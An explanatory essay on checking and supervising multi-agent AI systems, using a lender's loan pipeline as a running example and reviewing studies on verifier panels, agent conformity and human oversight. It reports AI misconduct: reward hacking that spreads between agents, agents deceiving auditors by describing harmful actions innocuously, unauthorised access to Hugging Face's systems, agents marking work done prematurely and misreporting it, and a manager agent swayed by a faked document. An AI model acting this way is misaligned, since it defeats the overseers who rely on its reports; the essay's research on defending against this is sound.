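Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found this pattern when models checked mathematical proofs. Majority voting over repeated checks made almost no difference. Their preferred method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this method caught 82% of flawed proofs, up from about 66% with a single check, but it accepted 85% of sound proofs, down from 92%.

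The true number of false alarms was probably lower than the human grades implied. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained critical errors the graders had missed, six had minor errors, and only four of the rejections were baseless. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. Any-reject therefore suits checkers that can usually point to a real fault, because adding checkers that object at random mostly adds baseless rejections.

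In Zhou and Lin's study, a panel of three models was guessing when it checked claims without the source texts. A majority vote accepted 43% of claims with altered numbers and 58% of true claims. Requiring all three models to accept a claim roughly halved both rates, to 20% and 27%, so the stricter rule reduced wrong acceptances mainly by accepting fewer claims of either kind.

Many builders compromise by letting the checkers decide when they agree and sending disagreements to a stronger check. Zhou and Lin also tried this, checking only split votes against the source. The panel then accepted 76% of true claims, but it still accepted 20% of altered ones because Zhou and Lin did not recheck claims that all three models had accepted. When they instead checked every claim that a majority had accepted, the panel no longer accepted any altered claims. This took about half as many calls as checking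 every claim against the source, but true claims that the panel had initially rejected stayed rejected.

A lender that escalates only disagreements should likewise have someone read a random sample of the files on which its checkers agree.

### A panel that could not say yes

*VIVA LA VIDA*, by Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), describes a panel whose voting rule looked cautious but had stopped working. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system to search for a proof of an open mathematical problem. Two parties exchange messages while an adversary erases part of the traffic, and the problem is to find the exact limit on how much erasure a code can survive. Mathematicians know that some codes survive the erasure of three-fifths of the traffic and that none survives two-thirds. No reference answer or proof-checking program was available, so language models had to judge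 the attempts.

The system had three gates. First, a coordinator decided whether an attempt claimed to be complete. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed it, and all three had to approve. Finally, an extractor collected lemmas (small intermediate results) from the attempts and reviews and stored them in a library for later attempts. Xu, Zheng and Han ran the system three times, each with a different model as the prover. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

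Twelve attempts reached the panel, which approved none of them. Ten of its 36 reviews failed to produce a judgement. In eight, the Claude verifier returned nothing the program could read, and in two the call to the model failed. The program stored all ten as "not approved", the same way it stored real rejections. Since approval had to be unanimous, 10 of the 12 attempts could not have passed, however good the proof was. The runs finished normally, and the operators saw no error.

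Each rule was sensible by itself. A failed check shouldn't let work through, and requiring unanimous approval guards against one lenient reviewer. Together, the rules made the panel reject everything, which from the outside looks the same as a panel reviewing bad work.

The panel may still have prevented some mistakes. In three of the 12 events, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution all three times, while one with only the GPT verifier would have announced none, so the panel's value depends on which single checker it replaces. No expert ruled on the three contested attempts. The study also never had one model review the same attempt twice, so its results don't show whether a second model helps more than a second review by the same model.

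The third problem was in the library, where 24 of the 93 lemmas that the system added came from reviews. Every review in the study criticized a rejected attempt. One stored lemma reads "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The reviewer was correcting the arithmetic in an attempt, but the extractor kept the correction without the argument it was meant to refute, so it would appear to a later prover as an established result about the open problem.

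Later provers did see these lemmas, since 174 of the 1,469 answers the library gave them cited at least one. Xu, Zheng and Han point out that this measures exposure, not harm, and that the 24 lemmas aren't necessarily false. The other 69 also came from unapproved attempts. The study covers one problem and three runs, so its percentages are weak evidence about other systems. It is useful because it shows how the failure happened, and other builders can check their own code for the same combination of rules.

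### Separating a rejection from a missing verdict

A lender can avoid the first failure by recording a missing verdict as its own outcome, separate from "cannot determine", which a checker returns after reading the file and finding too little evidence. If each of three checkers independently fails to return a verdict 5% of the time, an any-reject rule that counts missing verdicts as rejections will hold about 14% of sound files for that reason alone.

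Leaving out the missing vote also causes a problem, because it reduces a panel of three to a panel of two, with a higher miss rate, on exactly the files where something went wrong. The program should call the checker again, then try a substitute if that fails. If the substitute fails too, the program should send the file to staff with a note that the check is incomplete. Someone should also get an alert if one checker starts failing more often.

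The lender can test for a stuck panel by regularly submitting a file it knows is sound. If the panel rejects it, staff should find out why before trusting the other rejections. This test would probably have exposed the fault in the Berkeley system on the first day. The earlier tests with planted faults would not have exposed it, because a panel that rejects everything catches every planted fault.

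Stored criticism needs similar care. A reviewer might explain the payslip agent's mistake by writing that an income of $48,000 a month would give the applicant a debt-to-income ratio of 3.75%. If another agent copies only the ratio into the applicant's notes, the drafting agent may use the wrong figure. Xu, Zheng and Han suggest either not extracting facts from reviews or labelling each extracted fact with the claim it was meant to refute.

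### Checking the checker's reasons

Instead of having every checker examine the work, as in a panel, a system can have a second layer check the first layer's verdicts, which researchers call meta-verification. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model that writes and checks proofs. They first rewarded the verifier for giving each proof the same score as a human expert, but it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score.

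With this second layer in training, the average quality of the verifier's fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The meta-verifier graded the reports itself, so the true gain may be smaller. The accuracy of the verifier's proof scores didn't change. Better fault reports are still useful, because a worker told of a fault that doesn't exist may damage sound work while trying to correct it.

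Shao and colleagues also combined the two kinds of layer to label new proofs. The verifier looked for faults in several runs, and the meta-verifier examined each reported fault several times, with a majority deciding whether it was real. A proof received the low score if enough runs had found a confirmed fault, and counted as correct if none had. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

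The design uses any-reject to find faults and majority voting to filter out false alarms, because each rule is well suited to its task. For the lender, suppose that three correlated checkers under any-reject miss 10.4% of faults and wrongly reject 9.6% of sound files. A second layer reviews every rejection and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, but also 5% of the real faults. The false-alarm rate falls to about 1% and the miss rate rises to 14.9%, both slightly better than under a majority vote of the same three checkers. Because the second layer reviews only rejections, it cannot catch faults that the first layer missed.

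On the hardest problems, the finished model kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks by the same model or it reached a limit. At the correlation that Kohli measured between different models, 64 checks would be equivalent to only about two and a half independent ones, and repeated runs of one model are probably more correlated. Shao and colleagues therefore had human experts grade the results. The experts judged that the model had completely solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Correlated checks can evidently still be useful when the checker is good at the task, although expert grading was needed to establish this.

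Later projects have used meta-verification away from live decisions. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a mathematics system that uses it only to prepare training data. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier compares a checker's report with expert annotations and is instructed not to regrade the proof. Comparing a report with annotations is much easier than judging it without knowing the answer, and it limits how far the meta-verifier can repeat the checker's mistakes. A lender could use the same method to score its checkers on files that staff have already labelled.

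### Tiers and chains

Another arrangement passes work upwards. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) presents an AI system for health care that copies a hospital's hierarchy, with several tiers of agents and a routing step that sends more complex cases to more of them. The system did better than single agents and conventional oversight on five safety benchmarks. Removing parts of it showed that the lower tiers were crucial. That makes sense, because a senior tier can't correct a case that never reaches it. In one test, feedback from doctors raised performance on medical triage from 40% to 60%.

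In the earlier loan-payment example, replacing the stronger model with a perfect one would have caught one more of the ten faulty payments, but not the one that the cheap filter had cleared. A lender with money for one improvement should therefore find out which tier misses the faults, and it may well be the cheapest one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a longer chain, meant for systems too capable for anyone to check directly. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is a contest between an overseer and the model it watches, and the chance that every overseer wins is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each one, so each contest is easier for the overseer to win, but there are more contests to win.

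The best number of steps balances these effects. Suppose a single overseer has a 50% chance of success across the whole gap. Two smaller steps that each succeed 75% of the time give the chain a 56% chance of success, but four steps that each succeed 85% of the time give it only 52%. A longer chain isn't automatically safer because one failed overseer is enough to break it, whereas a panel under any-reject needs only one checker to catch a problem.

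## When supervisory agents are swayed by the agents they check

Two checkers with nothing in common can still make the same mistake if one reads the other's verdict first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors, from "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail together. Choosing a different model may help with monoculture collapse. Conformity bias depends on what an agent reads before it decides, so it can affect a checker that did well when the lender tested it alone.

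In the misread payslip example, the file reaches the reviewer with a note from the payslip agent that the income is confirmed, one from the scoring agent that the risk is low, and one from the drafting agent recommending approval. All three notes rest on the same reading of one payslip, even though they look like three separate opinions in favour of the loan.

### How often agents give up a correct answer

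Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models that anyone can download. Each model answered questions alone, then again after reading that four peers agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models switched 22.8% of their correct answers to the peers' answer on a broad multiple-choice test. They switched 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on factual questions without answer options. Even a single wrong peer changed 11.2% of correct answers on the broad test.

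Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. But even among correct answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% on the broad test and 34.4% on the science questions. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as a human baseline, participants went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time.

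The effect on a reviewer could be large, because workers nearly always write in their notes that a faulty file is fine. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 of 100 faulty files. If the notes lead it to abandon 22.8% of its correct verdicts, it catches only 62, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 38%.

The rate of conformity varied widely between models, though, from 1.8% to 83.7% on the broad test. More accurate models conformed less, but size made no difference within the range tested. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may conform less. The peers' wording also had some effect. A wrong answer was less persuasive when peers asserted it with great certainty and slightly more persuasive when they added a one-line reason.

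### Objections that get lost in discussion

A group of agents can discuss a decision and still choose wrongly, even when its members together have the facts to choose correctly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

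Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation. An agent that disagrees with the majority may state the majority's answer anyway. Let c be how often this happens, and let a be the share of those cases in which the agent also adopts the majority's answer privately. When agents do voice disagreement, others may reconsider. Let γ be the rate at which this moves agents to the right answer, minus the rate at which it moves them away from it. In a team where almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by about

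1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority therefore grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the team can recover as long as agents withhold fewer than about 55% of their objections. If agents nearly always drop an objection once they have withheld it, so that a is 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

To test this, Mansuri and colleagues used nine models and compared what agents told their team with what they answered in a separate query that no other agent would see. As withholding rose relative to the limit, discussion improved less on a simple majority vote, and this trend was clear on three of four benchmarks. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. The agents communicated in a fixed format that left no room for argument, so the limit could be different for an ordinary discussion.

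Reasoning models withheld fewer objections but more often privately adopted the majority's answer. They also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Discussion helped more when reasoning was turned off. A stronger model can therefore be a worse panel member if the panel relies on members to share evidence against their own answers.

A verdict may also hide an objection that the agent still holds in some form. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that gave in to their peers at rates from 8% to 90%. Agents that gave in could still represent their original premise, though the signal was very weak in the model that gave in most often. A lender that stores only the panel's final decision has no record of such an objection.

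*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that agents agreed too early in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

### The manager in Project Vend

An agent can also sway its manager. In Project Vend, an experiment at Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets and handled requests for special treatment of customers.

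After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also saw nothing wrong with a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

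Reporters at The Wall Street Journal later tested the shop in their newsroom. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, and the reporters staged a "boardroom coup" against the manager, using a fake document in which the board suspended the manager's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on, and the manager accepted it after discussing it with Claudius. The manager thus relied on the agent it was supposed to restrain for information about its own authority.

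The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager. The company changed several things at once, so the results don't isolate the manager's effect. Anthropic attributes the manager's poor judgement partly to both agents running on the same model. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. A lender with a lenient drafting agent should likewise require a document for each exception before adding a manager agent to approve exceptions.

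### Investigating a break-in with analysis agents

A supervisor that reads a record of the agents' work afterwards can also be swayed. After OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

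Three people could not read all the transcripts, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work used roughly $400,000 in free model credits, about $300 per transcript.

The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a harmful action in innocuous terms, and the analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. The researchers then had a second analysis agent review the case. It made the error worse by treating approval from other agents in the group as a justification and suggesting that the first account might have overstated the problem.

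METR worries that such summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was, or exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. It also found ordinary mistakes: one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check because each message made little sense without its context. Changing the instructions helped somewhat.

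The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Hall and Thompson leave open whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company. METR's experience doesn't settle the question, because the bias could come from the shared developer or just from reading a long, one-sided account.

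METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without agents. Agents are easier to check on factual questions, because a wrong answer is much easier to spot than a charitable summary. One such question was how complete METR's transcripts were, which METR tested by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one.

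### Cheating that spreads despite rejection

A supervisor's decisions also influence the workers, sometimes in ways that undermine its supervision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, fixing the predictions and analysis in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label usually marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

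The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

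In the experiment with the AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, most agents copied the cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The code also shows other agents a method that passes the test. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but the method is still in the record.

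Cheating could also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid did not control whether most agents had a cheating neighbour. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

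A lender's payslip agent might cheat by copying the income from the application form, so that the automatic comparison between payslip and form always passes. Suppose 7% of payslip agents do this when working alone and 34% do it after seeing a rejected example. A reviewer that misses 20% of these cases would let copied incomes through in 1.4% of all files in the first situation and 6.8% in the second, even though its miss rate has not changed.

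A supervisor that can only reject work can't remove the example from the record or repair the test that made cheating attractive. If it also rejects honest work that fails a faulty test, it may make cheating more likely. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

The supervisor should therefore be able to move rejected work somewhere other workers can't read it, though nobody has yet tested whether this stops the spread. It should also be able to report a faulty test and accept "this cannot be completed" as a result. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

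These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for ordinary loan files, because an honest agent could never pass in them. Most payslips are readable, and an agent that reads them correctly has no reason to copy a shortcut. The risk is greatest for files that honest agents repeatedly fail to complete.

### Keeping a checker independent

One remedy is to give the reviewer a separate context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in a total of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts. A model that reviewed its work in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right, compared with 21.7% when it reviewed its work twice in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh-session score. The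 results therefore support using a fresh session for a second review more than for a first one.

Vaid's experiments provide stronger evidence that a fresh context can stop bad habits from carrying over. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time within the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat. In a loan system, starting a new reviewing session for each file is an easy way to get this benefit.

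Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions meant to reduce conformity. Those that made models better at keeping correct answers also made them worse at accepting correct answers from others. The strongest published instruction, which asked models to reflect, saved 7.9 percentage points of correct answers on the broad test but lost 15.3 points of useful corrections. Such an instruction helps overall only if cases where the reviewer is right and its peers are unanimously wrong are about twice as common as cases where the reviewer is wrong and its peers are unanimously right. Anthropic's researchers likewise warn that making agents more sceptical in general would make them ignore a lone agent that has the decisive fact.

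Reasoning through the question before answering worked better, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the models could often derive the answer themselves. In those subjects, it preserved 7.2 points of correct answers and added 9.6 points of corrections. It did not help in the same way with factual recall or very hard science questions. This may be why reasoning did not help the teams Mansuri and colleagues studied, since an agent can't deduce a fact that only another agent has.

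Documents can give agents information that they can't get by reasoning. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that giving agents a search tool cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several sources, while assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. The lender's reviewer should therefore read the payslip and record the income before it sees the workers' figure or notes. Ordinary code can then compare the two figures, and if they differ, the reviewer can read the notes to work out why.

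Objections help if they are specific and arrive early. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, one correct dissenter among the wrong peers lowered conformity from 22.8% to 15.3%, while a devil's advocate that offered a different wrong answer made little difference. In Vaid's study, when an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and two did after two warnings. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A message in the team's chat reduced cheating, but an honest agent's note in the record did not.

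Each of the lender's checkers should therefore submit a verdict before it reads the others', and the program should keep that first verdict even if the checker later revises it. If a checker raises a specific objection, such as a mismatch between the payslip and the recorded income, the program should hold the file until someone answers it. Mansuri and colleagues also found that telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful.

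The evidence for using a different model as the judge is mixed. When the models could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while OpenAI's models copied the cheat to varying degrees. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's developer is a poor guide to whether it will copy cheats. Vaid's AI reviewer ran on the same model as the workers and still rejected almost every cheat, which suggests that giving the reviewer a separate task can matter more than using a different model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that how much a model conforms depends on who its peers appear to be, so the lender should also hide from the judge which model did the work.

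Whichever model the lender chooses as reviewer, it can measure how easily the workers sway that model by running it with and without the workers' notes on files already known to be faulty or sound. On the faulty files, the lender counts how many correct rejections the reviewer abandons after reading notes that say everything is fine. The lender also needs sound files that the reviewer wrongly rejects without notes, paired with notes that explain the apparent problem, because a reviewer that never changes its mind will keep raising the same false alarms.

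## What is left for human supervisors

People keep four jobs no matter how many agents check a loan. They set the criteria that the checkers apply, including how many bad loans the lender will tolerate. They decide the cases that checkers escalate and read a sample of the rest. They are also accountable for the result, because nobody can fine or sue an agent.

Ruling on escalated cases can occupy a whole department. The checker in the earlier example flags 650 of 10,000 files. If those 10,000 files arrive in one day and each flag takes five minutes to review, staff need about 54 hours, which is a day's work for nine people who can each read carefully for six hours. Three such people would have only about 100 seconds per flag. Suppose that, in their rush, they recognise only 60% of the 160 real faults among the flags. The lender then stops 96 of its 200 faulty files, or 48%, although the checker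 flagged 80% of them.

Five minutes is optimistic if the evidence is in a trace. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which the five agents of Magentic-One had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take half an hour, and reading 650 such logs would take 325 hours. Unless the lender hires more readers, or raises the checker's threshold and accepts more misses, its staff will read the logs faster.

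### Skills that fade with disuse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. An agent that is usually right sends its overseer long runs of requests that deserve approval, so approving becomes a habit and the overseer stops looking closely. This is known as approval fatigue. The overseer also no longer does the underlying work, and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognise a bad result. When a rare, serious error occurs, the overseer is therefore tired and out of practice.

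In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of the paper, adds that people need time to switch from watching to acting. An underwriter who hasn't assessed a self-employed applicant's accounts in two years faces the same difficulty when the agents escalate such an application, and they tend to escalate the hard ones.

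Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that this is happening with AI. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence of a cognitive downside.

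The evidence that people take shortcuts is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents makes them lose skill. The brain study was about writing essays, and much of the other research covers AI users in general. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same supervisors before and after months of supervising agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the system may learn to produce confident, oversimplified summaries. A lender could create a small version of this loop by adjusting its drafting agent to produce whatever staff approve fastest.

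### The case for filtering

The argument for supervisory agents is that people can't pay attention to everything, but agents can read it all and pass on the few cases that need a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale and recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands also supports this argument, since its monitor caught far more of them than its paid testers did.

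Filtering also gives readers more faults to find. One in 50 of the lender's files is faulty, so a careful reader of 20 unfiltered files has a 67% chance of finding no faults. Among flagged files, where about one in four is faulty, that chance is 0.3%. A reader who finds no faults in 20 flagged files therefore has good reason to suspect that their attention lapsed. This advantage disappears when faults are very rare, because readers then must dismiss long runs of false alarms.

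But filtering does not preserve skill, and it may speed up the loss by removing the ordinary files that underwriters would have practised on. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks that train new staff. A company might discover the loss of skill only when its agents fail and nobody knows how to do the work by hand.

Some people expect supervisors to adapt to agents as users adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. This is a reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail.

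The two sides are closer than they first appear. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, and suggest that guardian agents could watch human supervisors for signs of fatigue. The two sides still disagree about whether people who see only filtered cases stay skilled enough to judge them.

A trial could help settle this. The lender would randomly assign underwriters to two groups for six months, with equal hours. One group would read a random selection of all files, and the other only flagged files. Both would take a test without AI at the start and the end, and the lender would count the faults each group stopped. Filtering would be the better method if the flagged-files group stopped more faults and kept its test scores. If its scores fell, Mitchell and colleagues' concern would be justified, even if filtering stopped more faults in the short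 run. A third group that read flagged files but also did some work unaided each week would show whether practice prevents the loss. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of faults people catch, the lender would need roughly 300 test faults per group, and more if individual underwriters differ a lot.

### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Mitchell and colleagues don't think that better explanations from agents would be enough, because people rarely read them closely and the explanations can themselves be wrong. They propose changes to both software and working practices, and recommend using several together. In a lending office, some of them could look like this:

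| Measure | In the lender's office | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The underwriter records a view before seeing the agents' recommendation | Each file takes longer |
| Reviewing in batches | The underwriter sees all the changes to a file together | Urgent actions still need separate approval |
| Planting faults | Managers add files with known errors to the queue | Someone must remove them before they affect an applicant |
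| Working unaided | Each underwriter assesses some files without agents every week | Fewer files get done |
| Rotating staff | Underwriters alternate between reviewing and other tasks | The lender must train more people |
| Separating roles | Nobody who earns commission on a loan reviews it | The lender may have to change pay and targets |

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override agents and how long they take to respond. Neither figure is conclusive by itself, since a reviewer who overrides 1% of decisions may be careless, or the agents may be wrong only 1% of the time. Planting faults for the reviewer to catch can help show which is true, but it takes time. If an underwriter misses three of ten planted faults in a week, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. After ten weeks at the same rate, with 30 of 100 missed, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%.

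Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge staff performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an underwriter whose manager tracks the time spent on each file can leave every file open for five minutes without reading it.

### Sampling the files that no checker flagged

Staff who read only flagged files never see the faulty ones the checker missed, but finding those by sampling the unflagged files is slow. The random sample of 1,000 from the 9,350 unflagged files, described earlier, would include only about four of the 40 faulty ones. Reading it would take about 83 hours at five minutes a file, or just over four hours a day for a month of 20 working days.

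The lender can find more faults in the same time by sampling risky files more heavily. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged files come from applicants with irregular pay, and these contain half of the missed faults. If staff read 500 files from this group and 500 from the rest, they can expect to find about 12 faults instead of four. To estimate the total number of missed faults, the lender has to scale up each group's result separately, because risky files are overrepresented in the sample.

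A sample with no faults gives only limited reassurance. If staff find no faults in 300 random unflagged files, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, but 1% of 9,350 is about 93 bad files a day.

Staff should read the sample without knowing which files the checker flagged, or they may search the flagged ones for faults and skim the rest. If they also assess the sampled files without help from the agents, they can use the same review to measure how well the checker performs and to keep the underwriters in practice.

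### Expectations that nobody wrote down

Reviewers can apply only the criteria they have, and agents can break expectations that nobody thought to write down. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied these failures through users' reports. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, most of which focus on coding or on running and building AI systems. They excluded cases in which an agent lacked the ability to do a task and looked for those in which it did the work in a way that went against the user's expectations. They used a language model to help sort 6,623 such failures into 23 types.

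Setting criteria is a continuing job, because people may notice that a rule is missing only after an agent's work draws a complaint. In one post, a user wanted advice on a document, and the agent started rewriting it. In another, a company measured its support agent on how quickly it resolved customers' problems, so the agent marked problems as resolved before the customers had confirmed it. A lender's agent could likewise complete a loan file by phoning the applicant's employer before the applicant had told the employer about plans to move. Every figure would be right, so a reviewer that checked only the figures would accept the file. Staff could add a rule about contacting employers once someone complained.

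But complaints are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five types of failure. Before seeing any examples, only half could describe a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. A lender that wants to know what its agents do wrong should therefore show staff concrete scenarios instead of just asking them to report problems.

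Participants thought the types of failure they rated most severe, such as bypassing a security control or taking a serious action without asking, would also be the hardest to notice. This suggests that people would struggle to catch the most severe failures. But only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they estimated how noticeable a failure would be rather than trying to notice one. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the link between severity and difficulty of noticing.

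The most common longer-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of those that users described. After an agent misreported its own work, users tended to start checking the work themselves. One Reddit user complained that supervising the agent took several times longer than doing the task alone.

### Responsibility and the power to act

A person who notices a failure must also be able to act on it. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can do and how it fails, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button, without enough of the other three. Passi and Singh warn that the overseer then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

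Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why being able to observe the work matters. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, but it had used one fly's data for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to average speed. The researchers discovered this only by checking how the agent had reached the answer. A supervisor who could reject the result but couldn't see the record of the agent's steps would have had no reason to reject it.

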